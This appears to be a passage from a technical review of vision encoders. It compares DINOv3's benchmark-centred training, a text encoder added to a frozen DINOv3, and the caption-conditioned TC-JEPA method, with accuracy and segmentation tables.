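Retrieval raised accuracy by almost 16 points on iNaturalist and 1.9 on ImageNet, but by only 0.4 on ObjectNet. Balancing the groups helped more on ObjectNet, although it relied on DINOv2's features, which also came from benchmark-centred data.

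A tenth of DINOv3's training used ImageNet, so each ImageNet picture appeared about 320 times, while the other pictures appeared about twice each on average.

DINOv3's developers chose training pictures to resemble the tests, so its ImageNet accuracy is weaker evidence of how well it generalises. Yang and colleagues criticise this approach because it may produce good benchmark scores but make a model fragile on unfamiliar data.

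But the evidence for fragility is thin. DINOv3 estimated depth better than Pixio on the animated film Sintel. It also averaged 81.6% on six satellite classification tasks without satellite-specific training, slightly more than the 81.1% of a DINOv3 trained only on satellite images. Caption-trained encoders can benefit from familiar data too, since web captions name many of the objects that benchmarks test.

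### Adding a text encoder afterwards

DINOv3 can also classify pictures by name with a text encoder trained to match its features. Siméoni and colleagues froze the ViT-L version, added two transformer layers on top, and trained those layers and a new text encoder on captioned pictures with a contrastive loss. The text encoder learned to match both the class token and the average of the patch features.

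The models below are all ViT-L and were given only class names or captions in the tests. The retrieval column shows how often the top-ranked image for a COCO caption was the correct one.

| Encoder | ImageNet-1K | ObjectNet | Retrieval | ADE20K mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 76.6 | 72.3 | 37.1 | 6.0 |
| SigLIP 2 | 83.1 | 84.4 | 55.3 | 10.8 |
| PE | 83.5 | 84.7 | 57.1 | 17.6 |
| DINOv3 with text encoder | 82.3 | 80.5 | 45.6 | 24.7 |

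DINOv3 comes within 1.2 points of PE on ImageNet and is the best at segmenting image regions by name. It is much worse at matching images with full captions, which may depend on details and relationships that its image encoder was not trained to emphasise. This approach still requires captions, but only after the encoder has learned from images alone.

### Captions as hints for masked prediction

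Captions can also reduce the uncertainty in masked prediction. If a mask covers the background behind a dog, a caption that mentions a bookshelf makes a bare wall less likely. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) added captions to I-JEPA in *Text-Conditional JEPA for Learning Semantically Rich Visual Representations*. Their model, TC-JEPA, uses them only in pretraining.

A frozen language model, T5, turns each word $s$ of the caption into a vector, from which learned linear maps produce $k_s$ and $v_s$. At several layers of the predictor, each patch's features $q$ gather information from the words:

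$$q \leftarrow q + \sum_s a_s v_s, \qquad a = \mathrm{softmax}_s\big((Wq)^\top k_s\big) ,$$

where $W$ is another learned map. The target is still the features of the hidden patches, so training does not compare pictures with captions directly. Two further loss terms encourage each patch to match only a few words, and the same ones at every layer. Without those terms, performance dropped considerably. Using a single vector for the whole caption also gave worse results, especially for segmentation, presumably because it can't link individual words to patches.

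TC-JEPA adds captions to I-JEPA's training. With ImageNet-1K images, this raised linear-probe accuracy from 77.5% to 79.6% for a ViT-L and from 79.3% to 80.4% for a ViT-H, and it raised the ViT-H's ADE20K score from 36.9 to 39.5. The benefit was larger with more data. On the 13 million images of ImageNet-21K, I-JEPA's ViT-L reached 77.2%, no better than with ImageNet-1K, while TC-JEPA's reached 82.1%.

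Huang and colleagues also report a lead of 16.6 points over SigLIP 2 on ADE20K. That figure is unreliable because they list SigLIP 2's ViT-L at 24.6, whereas Siméoni and colleagues measured 43.6.

Comparing TC-JEPA with other methods that use captions is more informative. The ViT-B encoders below were trained on the same 15 million web images. SPARC and DreamLIP are contrastive methods that match captions to parts of an image, and use the same additional captions as TC-JEPA. The scores on dense tasks come from fine-tuning.

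| Method | ImageNet-1K | COCO detection | ADE20K mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 66.5 | 43.6 | 47.8 |
| SPARC | 73.4 | 52.0 | 52.3 |
| DreamLIP | 75.2 | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| TC-JEPA | 77.1 | 54.5 | 55.2 |

TC-JEPA led on all three tests. With about twice as many images, it stayed ahead on the dense tasks, but DreamLIP scored higher on ImageNet (78.6% vs. 77.3%). An encoder can therefore learn from captions without losing local detail, although CLIP's results might suggest otherwise.

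ShareGPT4V, a model that describes pictures, wrote the extra captions, which averaged more than eight sentences per ImageNet photograph. People didn't have to write them, but ShareGPT4V was itself trained on pictures paired with text. Its captions may also name the object in a photograph, which would give TC-JEPA much the same information as an ImageNet label.
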